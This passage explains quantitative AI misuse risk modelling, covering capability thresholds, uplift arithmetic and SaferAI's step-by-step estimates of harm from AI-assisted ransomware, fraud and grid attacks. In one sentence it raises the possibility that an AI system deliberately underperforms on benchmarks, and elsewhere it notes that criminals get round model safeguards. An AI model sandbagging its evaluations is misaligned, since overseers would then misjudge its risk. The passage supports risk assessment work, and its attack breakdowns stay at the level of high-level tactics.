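Koessler and colleagues propose a middle course in which a company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, the most harm or the highest chance of harm that it will accept. Analysts then use a risk model to find the level of capability at which an AI system would exceed that limit, given certain safeguards. This level becomes the capability threshold, and testers compare each new model with it.

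In the invented example from the previous section, criminals without AI make 100 attempts a year, the three steps succeed with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, and each success costs $2 million. Suppose a regulator will accept at most $5 million a year of added harm from an AI system that helps only with the middle step and leaves the number of attempts unchanged:

100 × (P₁ − 0.04) × $2 million = $5 million

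P₁ = 0.065

The overall probability of success may rise from 0.04 to at most 0.065. If the other two steps stay at 0.5 and 0.4, the middle step may rise from 0.2 to at most 0.065 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4), or 0.325. The capability threshold is the test result that corresponds to 0.325, and finding that result is a separate, hard problem. If criminals began making 200 attempts a year for reasons unrelated to the AI system, the limit for the middle step would fall to about 0.26 without any change in the system.

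Thresholds set this way are easier to compare across dangers. Without a common measure of harm, a company might accept far more risk from hacking than from biology without noticing. Koessler and colleagues also argue that companies have tended to ask whether a capability could lead to disaster without asking how likely that is. This can make thresholds too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

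They still want capability thresholds to guide most decisions, because they consider the results of model evaluations "significantly less uncertain" than risk estimates. Risk estimates would inform the choice of threshold without determining it, and could also serve as a check on a particular release. If the estimated risk exceeded the limit, for instance, the company might have to notify its board or run more tests.

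This division of labour has two weaknesses. A threshold derived from a poor risk estimate is also poor, however precisely testers can measure a model against it. The Mythos judgements also suggest that the difference in certainty is smaller than it seemed in 2024, since testers can be sure that a report scored 3 out of 10 and still be unsure whether the model could replace an expert. The proposal's more reliable advantage is that a company can set its threshold early, before it has a finished model to sell.

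### What a capability score leaves out

Like Touzet and colleagues, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that capability tests alone do not measure risk. They say an assessment should also cover whether attackers would adopt the model and how much damage they could then do. In their case study of language models as assistants for hackers, the models usually complied with requests, but their answers were only moderately accurate. They judged the risk from this use to be moderate because the help gave attackers a limited advantage and had limited potential for impact.

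The accuracy result is out of date, since it describes models from early 2025 or before. The argument about adoption and impact does not depend on that result, because even a model that answered every question correctly would add little risk if attackers had no use for the answers.

The running example shows how much these omissions can matter. Suppose a test correctly shows that an AI system raises the middle step from 0.2 to 0.4, which alone gives an uplift of $8 million a year. Each row below changes one thing the test does not measure.

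| What the test omits | Change to the example | Uplift per year |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks, and how often | 500 attempts instead of 100 | $40 million |
| The target's defences | The last step succeeds with probability 0.1, not 0.4 | $2 million |
| Other bottlenecks | The attack also needs a corrupt insider, whom attackers find one time in 20 | $0.4 million |
| Other capabilities | The system also raises the last step from 0.4 to 0.8 | $24 million |
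| Harm per success | $20 million instead of $2 million | $80 million |
| Safeguards | Nine attackers in ten cannot get the system to help and carry on without it | $0.8 million |

The score is the same in every row, but the largest uplift is 200 times the smallest.

Two systems can also earn the same score for different abilities. Suppose systems A and B each solve 60 of the 100 tasks in a hacking benchmark. A is good at writing deceptive emails and raises the chance of success at the first step from 0.5 to 0.6, while B is good at moving through a victim's network and raises the chance at the middle step from 0.2 to 0.4. On the original assumptions, A adds $1.6 million of expected harm a year and B adds $8 million. If B's developer installs safeguards that stop nine attackers in ten, the harm B adds falls to $0.8 million, half of A's, though both systems still score 60.

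Anthropic sells two products, Fable and Mythos, that share the same underlying model and so have identical underlying capabilities (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. It isn't obvious which carries more risk. Fable reaches many more people, some of them malicious, but Mythos would give more help to anyone who slipped through the vetting.

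Safeguards can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* records that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. If nearly all the blocked queries were harmless, this added little risk. An analyst could not tell whether they were from the model's biology scores, and would need to know how many dangerous requests the old filters had stopped and how many of those the new ones let through.

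Information about attackers also has to come from elsewhere. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) reports that in September the company disclosed that it had caught several scientists and state-backed groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biological research. These cases show that some people seek such help, but not how many, because Anthropic can count only the users it catches, and others may use different models.

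Setting a separate threshold for each capability can also miss the harm from capabilities combined. In the example, doubling the middle step adds $8 million a year, and so does doubling the last step, but doubling both adds $24 million. A company that tested the two abilities against separate limits of $10 million would approve both. Koessler and colleagues sketch a pathway in which terrorists steal an AI model and then use it to develop a biological weapon, so skill at hacking contributes to a biological risk. Jackson and colleagues describe an attempt to address this problem, a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues in which assessors examine how capabilities interact and which could be the bottleneck.

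### The danger of false precision

Defenders of capability thresholds can accept that all six factors matter and still refuse to put numbers on them. Suppose an analyst's estimate of each factor could be up to three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the product is typically uncertain by a multiple of 3^√6, or about 15. An estimate of $8 million a year could then mean anything from about $0.5 million to $120 million. If all the errors are in the same direction, the multiple is 3⁶, or 729.

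A company that wants to release its model could choose convenient values within these ranges and present the result as science. Koessler and colleagues warn that such numbers would have "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to ask different assessors about different steps. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate the uplift in acquiring a pathogen and another the uplift in releasing it, so neither could easily steer the total.

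A company that sets a threshold at "significantly help" without giving numbers is still assuming something about how many people would use the help and how much harm they would do. Since it has not written these assumptions down, nobody else can correct them.

The danger is also smaller if the analyst publishes the whole range. A range from $0.5 million to $120 million is too wide to show whether an AI model meets a $5 million limit, so the decision would have to rest on a capability threshold. The risk model can still help identify which factor contributes most to the uncertainty. If that factor is the number of attackers, more capability tests will not narrow the range much.

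## The case for estimating every step: the six-step method

In December 2025 SaferAI published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which sets out a procedure for estimating all of these factors, and each step of an attack, separately. Murray and colleagues apply it to cyberattacks. Analysts choose scenarios, split each one into parts and estimate every part for a world without AI. They then pick tests that indicate what an AI system can do, ask experts how each estimate would change with different test results, and combine the answers into an estimate of expected harm per year.

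### Why SaferAI wants numbers

SaferAI's main argument for numerical estimates is that they can be proved wrong. If an analyst predicts that AI will increase losses from cybercrime tenfold and losses barely move, something in the model needs correcting, whereas almost any later figure is compatible with a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase them. One of SaferAI's models, for example, predicts that ransomware gangs will each make many more attacks once AI systems can solve every task in BountyBench, a test built from real software flaws. The researchers expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice.

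However, a failed prediction would not show which estimate was wrong. Losses might stay flat because AI gave attackers little help, because few attackers used it, or because defences improved.

Separate estimates are more immediately useful for showing where experts disagree. When nine security specialists estimated the parts of one ransomware scenario, they disagreed about whether an AI system that is good at hacking would also help criminals extract payment. Some thought it would make the criminals more persuasive, especially those who write poor English. Others expected company policy and professional negotiators to determine whether victims paid. If the organisers had asked only for the yearly damage, the specialists might have given different totals without anyone learning why.

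Numbers also let people set limits and compare dangers. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Touzet and colleagues add that analysts should map the harm pathway before estimating anything, because otherwise people tend to measure whatever existing tests cover.

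### Choosing the scenarios

The analyst begins by listing possible actors, targets and methods of attack. For cyberattacks, SaferAI took the actors from a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND. The lowest level is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 to spend. The middle level is about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, and the highest is the most capable states working on their top priorities. SaferAI took the targets from official US and British lists of critical industries, and the methods from an analysis of attempts to use AI in real attacks.

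These lists give 560 combinations. The researchers favoured combinations common in historical records and dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking a power grid. They also removed near-duplicates and any scenario in which they expected AI to make a negligible difference. Four cybersecurity experts helped to refine the list, and the final version has nine scenarios. They range from an amateur who diverts invoice payments by email to a state hacking unit that steals missile designs. Two pairs of scenarios differ mainly in the size of the victim, so that the researchers could look for target uplift.

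SaferAI selected scenarios in which it expected AI to help, so the average uplift across the nine probably overstates the average across all cyberattacks. The selection also favours attacks that have happened before. The researchers accept this for estimates about the next 12 months because they think wholly new attacks, such as AI worms that target self-driving cars, will probably be a small part of the total in that time.

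In one of the nine scenarios, a ten-person gang extorts money from a company with 75 to 250 employees. The gang gets in through a flaw in a public-facing web application, copies the company's files, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom.

### When to stop splitting

Each model uses the formula for expected harm, with the number of actors kept separate from the attempts each one makes.

Murray and colleagues break down the probability of success in the most detail, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' behaviour that lists 14 broad aims (tactics) and many specific methods (techniques). The tactic "lateral movement", for example, means spreading from one machine to others on the victim's network. The researchers decided against mapping one representative network in full and tracing every route through it, because no single network represents all the victims, data on individual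 set-ups are scarce, and experts would have to estimate too many numbers.

Splitting makes each question narrower and shows which steps contribute most to the risk, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges costs as well. An expert may know how often gangs get into small companies without knowing how often each method works, and any list of methods will miss some. Two experts may also picture different methods when they answer, in which case their combined estimates may describe an attack that nobody would carry out. SaferAI therefore follows several rules:

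- Keep splitting until an expert can estimate each step and the model covers every way in which AI could affect it.
- Include a step only if the attack fails without it.
- Leave out a step if other steps already account for the same failure. The chance of running a malicious program, for instance, may already include the chance of evading antivirus software.
- Avoid steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path.
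- Do not split a step if records show how often it succeeds but not by what means, or if nobody knows which methods the attacker would use, as with state hackers.
- Do not split a step that almost always succeeds, since this would hardly change the result.

In some scenarios, the researchers assign a probability of 100 per cent to preparatory steps, such as gathering information about the victim. A gang that fails to prepare never starts an attack, so the researchers account for such failures by lowering the number of attempts. If AI improves the preparation, experts have to remember to include that benefit in another estimate, such as the chance of gaining access.

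The rules leave a lot to judgement, particularly about what an expert can estimate. Jackson and colleagues, who include SaferAI staff, still listed the right level of detail as an open question in September 2026.

### Joining the steps

An attack succeeds only if every tactic in the model succeeds, so the researchers multiply the tactics' probabilities of success. When they split a tactic into techniques, they join the techniques with one of three gates. The table uses invented figures for two techniques that work independently, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3.

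| Gate | What the attacker needs | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Both techniques must work | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| OR | The attacker can try both, and one must work | 1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.72 |
| CHOICE | The attacker can try only one, and it must work | 0.45, if half of attackers choose each |

A CHOICE gate suits an attacker who could smuggle data out through disguised network traffic or on an insider's memory stick, but would risk exposure by trying both. Using an OR gate here would overstate the probability by more than half.

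SaferAI also calculates steps shared by several routes only once, because counting them separately for each route would overstate the probability of success. Suppose an attacker has two ways into a network, each with a probability of 0.5, and must then complete a later step with a probability of 0.2. The probability that at least one way in works is 0.75, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. Calculating 0.1 for each complete route and then joining the routes with an OR gate would give 0.19, because this gives the attacker two tries at the later step.

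### Setting the baseline

For the baseline, Murray and colleagues estimate a most likely value and a range for each part of the scenario, using government and police reports, security companies' surveys and individual cases.

Published figures often conflict, as the researchers' working notes on ransoms show. One survey put the average payment by companies of this size at $106,000, which the researchers treated as a median. They needed the mean, which is higher because of a few very large payments, and estimated it at $550,000 from the ratio of mean to median in earlier data. They then assumed that 30 per cent of victims pay, a figure that two companies tracking ransoms support, and arrived at $165,000 per successful attack. In the survey, however, 56 per cent of victims had paid and recovered their data, and using that share would have given $308,000.

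As a check, they worked out what each gang member would earn. The answer, perhaps $150,000 a year after costs, seemed plausible to them.

Anterola and colleagues propose a similar approach for biological weapons, where analysts have no comparable records and depend more on expert panels. They want these panels to include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence as well as biosecurity experts.

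At least one cybersecurity expert reviews each baseline, and SaferAI usually accepts the suggested changes. To test whether a reviewer would notice errors, the researchers altered three of the twelve probabilities in a ransomware scenario and rewrote the supporting explanations to match.

| Step | Original estimate | Altered estimate | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious programs | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
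| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | Also a little high |
| Collecting files to steal | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

The reviewer objected to all three altered values, and the only replacement suggested, 60 per cent, was close to the original. SaferAI concluded that the process works as planned, at least for cyberattacks, but one reviewer's comments are weak evidence. The researchers had warned the reviewer that some values might be false, which gave the reviewer reason to be unusually suspicious. They also do not report the comments on the nine unaltered values. A reviewer who objected to most of those too would have caught the false values without being able to tell them from the real ones. The alterations were also large, at 20 to 65 percentage points. A reviewer could more easily miss an honest mistake of ten points, especially since, as Murray and colleagues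 acknowledge, seeing a finished model may bias experts towards its numbers.

### Choosing risk indicators

Nobody can observe how often a gang would succeed with a new AI system, so the researchers need risk indicators. They considered four kinds. Uplift trials and red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw out harmful behaviour, give the fullest evidence, but they are expensive and go out of date when the next AI system arrives. AI incident reports are too scarce. SaferAI chose benchmarks because they are cheap and testers can run the same one on every new system.

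A benchmark qualifies if the best AI systems still score well below the maximum, other researchers accept it as a good measure, and its tasks resemble steps in the scenario. To keep the estimation simple, SaferAI also required realistic tasks instead of multiple-choice questions, fixed scoring instead of grading by another AI system, and tasks it could rank by difficulty. It picked Cybench and BountyBench from more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks.

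A benchmark stays useful only while AI systems score well below the maximum. By late 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving 55 per cent of the Cybench tasks that its developer ran, more than four times GPT-4o's share in May 2024. Once every new system solves all the tasks, the benchmark can no longer be used to tell them apart.

The researchers matched each step of the scenario to whichever benchmark fit it better, BountyBench or Cybench, though sometimes neither fit well. BountyBench suits the step of getting into the network because its tasks include attacks on public-facing software. They used Cybench for ransom negotiation, reasoning that some of its tasks involve cryptography and that better encryption might strengthen the gang's position. This is close to measuring whatever a test exists for, a practice that Touzet and colleagues criticise.

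The researchers turned the tasks into a scale by ranking them from easiest to hardest. They ranked the Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so an AI system ranked its 47 tasks in four ways. The researchers then merged the rankings and asked a security expert to check part of the result.

AI systems do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues knew of was for a system that had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. To place the system on the scale, they added up these ranks, which gives 113, and then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the risk model treats the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. In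 the actual test, it had solved two of those 14 and three much harder tasks.

### Asking the experts

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each step of the ransomware scenario, the experts estimated how likely the gang was to succeed with an AI system's help, given the hardest task that the system could solve. Solving a task meant succeeding at it more than nine times in ten. The experts had to assume that the system could also solve all easier tasks and would usually fail at harder ones. SaferAI encouraged them to consider what other skills such a system would probably have. The experts also answered similar questions about the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the harm.

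Each expert gave estimates for five tasks of increasing difficulty. With ten parts to estimate, this came to 50 sets of numbers per round. An analyst can interpolate between the five estimates to get values for other scores, including scores that no AI system has reached yet. An uplift trial can't provide these values because it measures only existing systems.

To limit the work, SaferAI does not ask about steps that succeed at least 85 per cent of the time without AI. AI cannot improve any one of these steps by much, but small improvements multiply. If a scenario has three such steps at 90 per cent each and AI makes all three certain, the overall chance of success rises by a factor of 1.37, which the model would miss.

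The experts followed IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a version of the Delphi method in which they meet to discuss their first estimates before giving a second and final set. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, led the discussion online. The experts did not have to agree or change their answers.

For every estimate, an expert gives four numbers:

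1. the lowest plausible value
2. the highest plausible value
3. a best guess
4. the expert's confidence, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest

This order should reduce overconfidence, since the expert has to consider both extremes before making a best guess. The range covers only uncertainty about the average chance of success across all such attacks. For example, an expert could be certain that half of attacks succeed at a step while knowing that some companies are far easier to attack than others.

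Estimating one scenario can take each expert up to a month of part-time work, so the nine experts estimated only the ransomware scenario. AI systems playing the role of experts estimated the other eight scenarios.

### From one answer to a yearly figure

The simulation needs a full curve for each estimate instead of four numbers. For probabilities, SaferAI uses the Beta distribution, a family of curves that stay between 0 and 1 and can skew in either direction. For example, the reviewer in the test with altered values estimated 60 per cent for running malicious programs, with a range from 40 to 80 per cent. If the reviewer was 90 per cent sure of this range, a Beta distribution with parameters 9 and 6 fits the answer well. Its mean is 9 ÷ (9 + 6) = 0.6, and about 90 per cent of the curve lies between 0.4 and 0.8. If the reviewer had been less sure of the same range, the curve would be flatter,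 with more of it outside the range.

The number of attackers and the cost of an attack have no natural upper limit. For these, SaferAI uses the PERT distribution, a Beta curve stretched between a minimum a and a maximum b, with its peak at m. Its mean is:

μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose a gang makes at least 50 attempts a year, at most 600 and most probably 100. The mean is (50 + 400 + 600) / 6 = 175, well above the most likely value because the curve extends much further above that value than below it. A computer, not the expert, chooses a and b to make the curve match the expert's range and confidence.

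To see how one answer affects the total, take the invented example in which criminals with AI make 180 attempts a year and each success costs $2 million. Let running the malicious program be the middle step, with probability x, and keep the other two steps at 0.5 and 0.4:

expected harm = 180 × 0.5 × x × 0.4 × $2 million = $72 million × x

The computer draws a value of x from the Beta curve. A draw of 0.5 gives $36 million, and a draw of 0.7 gives $50.4 million. Over thousands of draws the average is $43.2 million, and about 90 per cent of the results fall between $29 million and $58 million. In a full simulation the computer also draws values for the other factors, which widens the spread.

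When there are several experts, the computer picks one at random for each draw and takes every value from that person's curves. Suppose a second expert put x at about 0.2 and agreed about everything else. Half of the results would then cluster around $14 million and half around $43 million. The overall average would be about $29 million, a figure that both experts thought unlikely.

Drawing each step from a different expert would hide some of this disagreement. Suppose one expert gives each of three steps a probability of 0.6 and another gives each of them 0.2. If each draw uses one expert for all three steps, the overall probability is either 0.216 or 0.008, and the average is 0.112. If the computer instead picked an expert at random for each step, the average would fall to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064, and only a quarter of the draws would use the same expert throughout.

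The final distribution shows uncertainty about average yearly harm, not how much the harm varies from year to year. An attack that happens once a decade and costs $10 billion has an expected harm of $1 billion a year. If the experts were certain of both figures, the distribution would be a single spike at $1 billion, although no year would cost that amount. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the probability that annual damage exceeds some sum as an example of the method's output, but the simulation produces the probability that expected annual damage exceeds it.

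### Omissions that raise or lower the estimates

Bayesian networks often include a "leak" term for the chance that an attack succeeds by a route that is not in the model, much like Kaplan and Garrick's entry for everything the analyst has not thought of. SaferAI sets this term to zero for simplicity, though it acknowledges that its list of routes is incomplete. The omission matters most for difficult attacks. An unlisted route that works 1 per cent of the time adds only half a percentage point to the probability of success if the listed routes work 50 per cent of the time, but triples it if they work 0.5 per cent of the time.

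The estimates are also likely to be too low when harm has a fat tail, meaning that rare, extreme losses make up much of the average. Suppose 99 attacks in 100 cost $1 million each and the other costs $1 billion. The average is about $11 million, but an expert who has seen a few dozen attacks may never have seen a $1 billion one. SaferAI asks experts for a range around the average, which is hard to judge in such cases, and recommends modelling extreme losses separately.

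A third source of underestimation is the assumption that benchmark scores are accurate. If testers fail to draw out an AI system's full ability, or the system deliberately underperforms, the estimates for every scenario will be too low. SaferAI's researchers expect this uncertainty to be the largest in the model once analysts include it.

Other simplifications push the estimates up. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system, since criminals can still get round the safeguards on leading models. Adding a factor for the chance of getting past the safeguards would correct this, and they expect that factor to become more important as safeguards improve. They also leave out any response by defenders, whom they expect to adopt AI more slowly than attackers. They do not estimate whether the upward or downward errors are larger.

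The nine scenarios also don't add up to the total risk from cyberattacks. Experts could give credible estimates only for narrowly defined attacks, so the researchers often had to narrow the scenarios as they built them. A company deciding whether to release a model would want to know the model's effect on all cybercrime. Estimating that would take many more scenarios, each with its own baseline and round of questions for experts.

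## What the step-by-step method found for nine kinds of cyberattack

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine cyberattack models, the fullest application of the six-step method so far. For each scenario, they estimated the expected harm per year in three cases: attackers get no useful help from AI, they have the best AI systems of late 2025, or they have a hypothetical system that can solve the hardest tasks the researchers chose from Cybench and BountyBench.

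| Attacker | Target | Aim | Expected harm with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Small businesses, regional banks | Divert invoice payments | Rises most |
| One to three criminals | Clinics, law firms, schools | Steal data and threaten to publish it | Rises |
| One to three criminals | Small and medium companies | Steal passwords and sell them | Rises |
| Ten professionals | Banks, shops, telecoms firms | Knock online services offline | Rises |
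| Ten professionals | Companies with 75 to 250 staff | Ransomware | Rises |
| Ten professionals | Companies with revenue of $250 million to $1 billion | Ransomware | Falls |
| Leading state-backed group | Regional electricity company | Cause a power cut | Rises |
| Leading state-backed group | Electricity company with 7 to 9 million customers | Cause a power cut | Rises |
| A major state's best hacking unit | Aerospace and weapons contractor | Steal missile and aircraft designs | Falls |

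The researchers kept 11 of the 14 tactics in the ATT&CK catalogue as steps in the small-company ransomware model. They left out long-term access because a fast-moving gang may not need it, and evading defences and stealing passwords because other steps already covered them. They split the last tactic into two steps, disrupting the company and getting paid.

In the model, each step either succeeds or fails, and an attack causes no harm if any step fails. Barrett and colleagues list this as a limitation. A gang that copies a company's files but fails to encrypt them can still demand money, and the company has to pay for the clean-up, but the model puts the cost of this attack at zero.

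### The ransomware model in numbers

To estimate the number of gangs, the researchers started from about 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from larger criminal operators. They assumed that 200 of these were gangs of about ten people and that 40 per cent of those gangs, or 80, attacked companies of this size. They then assumed that 40 per cent of the 80 both copied and encrypted files, and that 29 per cent of those got in through software flaws, which leaves about ten gangs. Stricter or looser assumptions gave estimates from one to 40.

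The researchers had three figures for the number of attempts a gang makes each year. A gang's working hours would allow about 150, records of successful attacks suggested 350, and the income a gang would need to stay together suggested 400. They settled on 200. The two higher figures assume that about one attack in ten succeeds, but the success rate in the finished model is 6.4 per cent. At that rate, they would rise to about 550 and 625. A gang that made only 200 attempts would collect about four ransoms a year, instead of the twelve the researchers thought it would want.

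The table shows the most likely value of each estimate. The values with AI come from AI systems playing the role of experts. The rows for the whole attack and the yearly loss are simple products of the values above them.

| | No AI | Late-2025 AI | Benchmarks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious programs | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
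| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Four easier steps, combined | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Whole attack succeeds | 6.4% | 10% | 13% |
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Average cost per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Loss per year | $100 million | $250 million | $550 million |

The four easier steps, such as collecting files, each succeed 85 to 90 per cent of the time without AI, so the researchers did not ask how AI would change them. Two preparatory steps, which the model treats as certain, are not shown. Recovery makes up most of the cost of a successful attack. Without AI, it accounts for $650,000 of the $815,000, and ransom for the other $165,000.

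In the table, late-2025 AI improves any single step by at most 11 percentage points, but small improvements in five steps together raise the overall success rate from 6.4 to about 10 per cent. With slightly more gangs, attempts and damage, the estimated yearly loss is about two and a half times as high. The human experts who estimated the same scenario expected much larger increases.

The researchers checked their baseline against worldwide ransom payments. In their model, 100 criminals collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade earned as much per person, the total would be $600 million, reasonably close to a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. This supports the estimate of earnings per criminal but doesn't test the number of gangs in the scenario, which cancels out of the calculation.

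Multiplying the most likely values gives only a rough guide. In the full simulation, which draws from the whole range of each estimate, the most likely loss with late-2025 AI was $103 million, with a 90 per cent range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. With the benchmarks solved, it was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. These most likely losses are lower than the products in the table because a low draw for any one factor pulls down the whole result. The expected loss is the average of all the draws, and a few enormous ones put it well above the most likely loss. Comparing the simulated $103 million with the $100 million in the table's first column therefore does not show that AI made no difference.

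### Results across the nine scenarios

Estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios with late-2025 AI, and rose further once the benchmarks were solved. Barrett and colleagues call the results "illustrative at this time" and warn against reading them as forecasts. They consider the results useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to improve first, but not as a direct basis for decisions without further validation.

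The amateur who diverts invoice payments gained the most from AI. The AI estimators explained that existing systems could already write personalised emails and collect information about the people receiving them. Across the nine scenarios, the researchers found no clear relationship between attackers' skill and uplift, although the amateur's result fits the common expectation that AI helps beginners most. Nine scenarios that also differ in target and method could hardly settle the question.

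In some scenarios, most of the increase came only with the more capable system. For the attack on the large electricity company, the estimators consistently wrote that AI in 2025 could not help much with sophisticated break-ins. They thought a system able to solve the whole benchmark probably could, which would remove an obstacle to the rest of the attack.

Two pairs of scenarios differ in the victim's size. The ransomware pair showed no clear sign of target uplift, since the number of gangs attacking small companies rose while the number attacking large ones barely changed. The evidence from the electricity company pair was mixed, since more groups attacked the larger company but successful attacks increased more against the smaller one.

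### Which factors and steps account for the increase

Barrett and colleagues divided each change among four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the harm per success. No factor was consistently the most important, and one that explained most of the increase in one scenario could be negligible or negative in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. The AI estimators reasoned that attackers who strike more often need more equipment and are more likely to attract the police.

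The researchers also measured how much the distribution of total harm would change if they knew one factor exactly, and found that all four factors mattered to a similar degree. Researchers can in principle use a risk model to find which unknown is most worth researching, but in these nine cases, knowing any one factor exactly would not have narrowed the range of estimated harm very much.

Five attack steps had more influence than the rest: getting in, running malicious programs, gaining administrator rights, spreading through the network and causing the final damage. Their ranking varied between scenarios. Getting in was among the most important steps in many scenarios, but in a few its estimated chance of success fell when attackers had AI.

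For the ransomware scenario, SaferAI also used the human experts' estimates to ask where attacks most often fail. It gave each step a share of the total difficulty:

share of step t = −ln pₜ ÷ Σ(−ln pᵢ)

Here pₜ is the chance that step t succeeds, given that the earlier steps have. A step that works half the time counts for six to seven times as much as one that works 90 per cent of the time. Without AI, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle than spreading through the network. With late-2025 AI, spreading was the bigger obstacle, because AI helped a good deal with gaining administrator rights but little with spreading. A defender could use this to decide which step to strengthen defences against.

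The reversal is uncertain because the two steps have similar baseline values. The most likely values are 70 per cent for administrator rights and 65 per cent for spreading, which would make spreading the bigger obstacle from the start. Administrator rights probably came out as harder because the range for that step reaches down to 25 per cent, which lowers its average. The ranking therefore depends on the width of a range for which the researchers acknowledge they had little statistical evidence.

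### Why estimated risk fell in two scenarios

In the models, access to AI made attackers less dangerous in state espionage and in ransomware against large companies. Barrett and colleagues think two causes combined to produce this odd result.

The AI estimators predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, because the systems of 2025 could mislead users and waste their time, especially in espionage and in setting ransom demands for large companies. The method multiplies its factors, so even slight reductions compound. If four factors each fall by 5 per cent, expected harm falls by 19 per cent. All four factors fell in the espionage scenario.

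This explanation is plausible for a first trial of a new tool but less so for a whole year. A state's best hackers could stop using an AI system that slowed them down, and their results would return to the baseline. The estimators acknowledged that such hackers could probably limit the problem.

The other cause was statistical. The researchers had given many baseline factors wide, lopsided ranges. The AI estimators saw these ranges but often answered with narrower and more symmetrical ones, which can lower an average even when the most likely value goes up. Suppose, with invented figures, that the baseline ransom is most likely $1 million but could be anything from $0.1 million to $10 million. On the PERT distribution, the average is:

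(0.1 + 4 × 1 + 10) / 6 = $2.35 million

An estimator then decides that AI would raise the most likely ransom to $1.1 million, but gives a range of only $0.5 million to $2 million:

(0.5 + 4 × 1.1 + 2) / 6 = $1.15 million

The estimator expected AI to increase the ransom by 10 per cent, but the model shows the ransom falling by half. The fall comes entirely from the missing upper end of the range, which the estimator may have left out without intending it as a judgement about AI's effect.

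The same effect also lowered individual factors in three scenarios where total harm rose: data theft, password theft and attacks that knock services offline. Total harm in these scenarios would presumably have risen more without it.

Narrower ranges can also raise estimates, which Barrett and colleagues do not discuss. A probability cannot exceed 1, so when its most likely value is high, most of the range lies below that value. A Beta curve with parameters 2.4 and 1.6 peaks at 0.7 and has an average of 0.6. A narrower one with parameters 15 and 7 also peaks at 0.7, but its average is 0.68. An estimator who kept the same most likely value but gave a narrower range would therefore raise the step's average by about 13 per cent. Some of the reported increases could contain this error, and it would be harder to notice because everyone expected an increase. Asking estimators how much AI would multiply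 each baseline value, instead of asking for a new range, would avoid the problem in both directions.

### How far AI systems have moved since

The "late 2025" results describe a composite of two AI systems. For Cybench, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they treated as able to solve tasks that had taken the fastest human team up to 43 minutes. For BountyBench, they used an OpenAI coding agent that had solved 12.5 per cent of the tasks by May 2025. They warned that they had probably underestimated the uplift because the public leaderboard lacked newer systems.

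Cybench scores have since reached the maximum. In Anthropic's tests on 35 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 89 per cent of attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in all of them. According to AI World, Anthropic had by then declared the benchmark "no longer useful for tracking capability progression". The column for solved benchmarks now applies to existing systems for every step that the researchers tied to Cybench.

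In the ransomware estimate, Cybench determines the values for spreading through the network, encrypting files and the cost of an attack. Moving only these values to the last column raises the yearly loss by about 7 per cent. Moving the values tied to BountyBench, which include those for getting in and the number of gangs, would roughly double it. SaferAI found the same pattern in the human experts' answers, where risk depended far more on BountyBench scores than on Cybench scores.

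Current scores on BountyBench are harder to establish. The results database in Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* covers ten agents. *BountyBench* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, describes three kinds of task: finding a new flaw, exploiting a given flaw and fixing one. Barrett and colleagues used only the score for the first kind, which they considered the hardest and most relevant. But the gang in their ransomware scenario mostly relies on flaws that are already public, so the second kind seems closer to what it does. According to Stanford AI Lab, some agents already solved between 40 and 67.5 per cent of the exploitation tasks in 2025, so a model built on these scores would have started much further up the scale.

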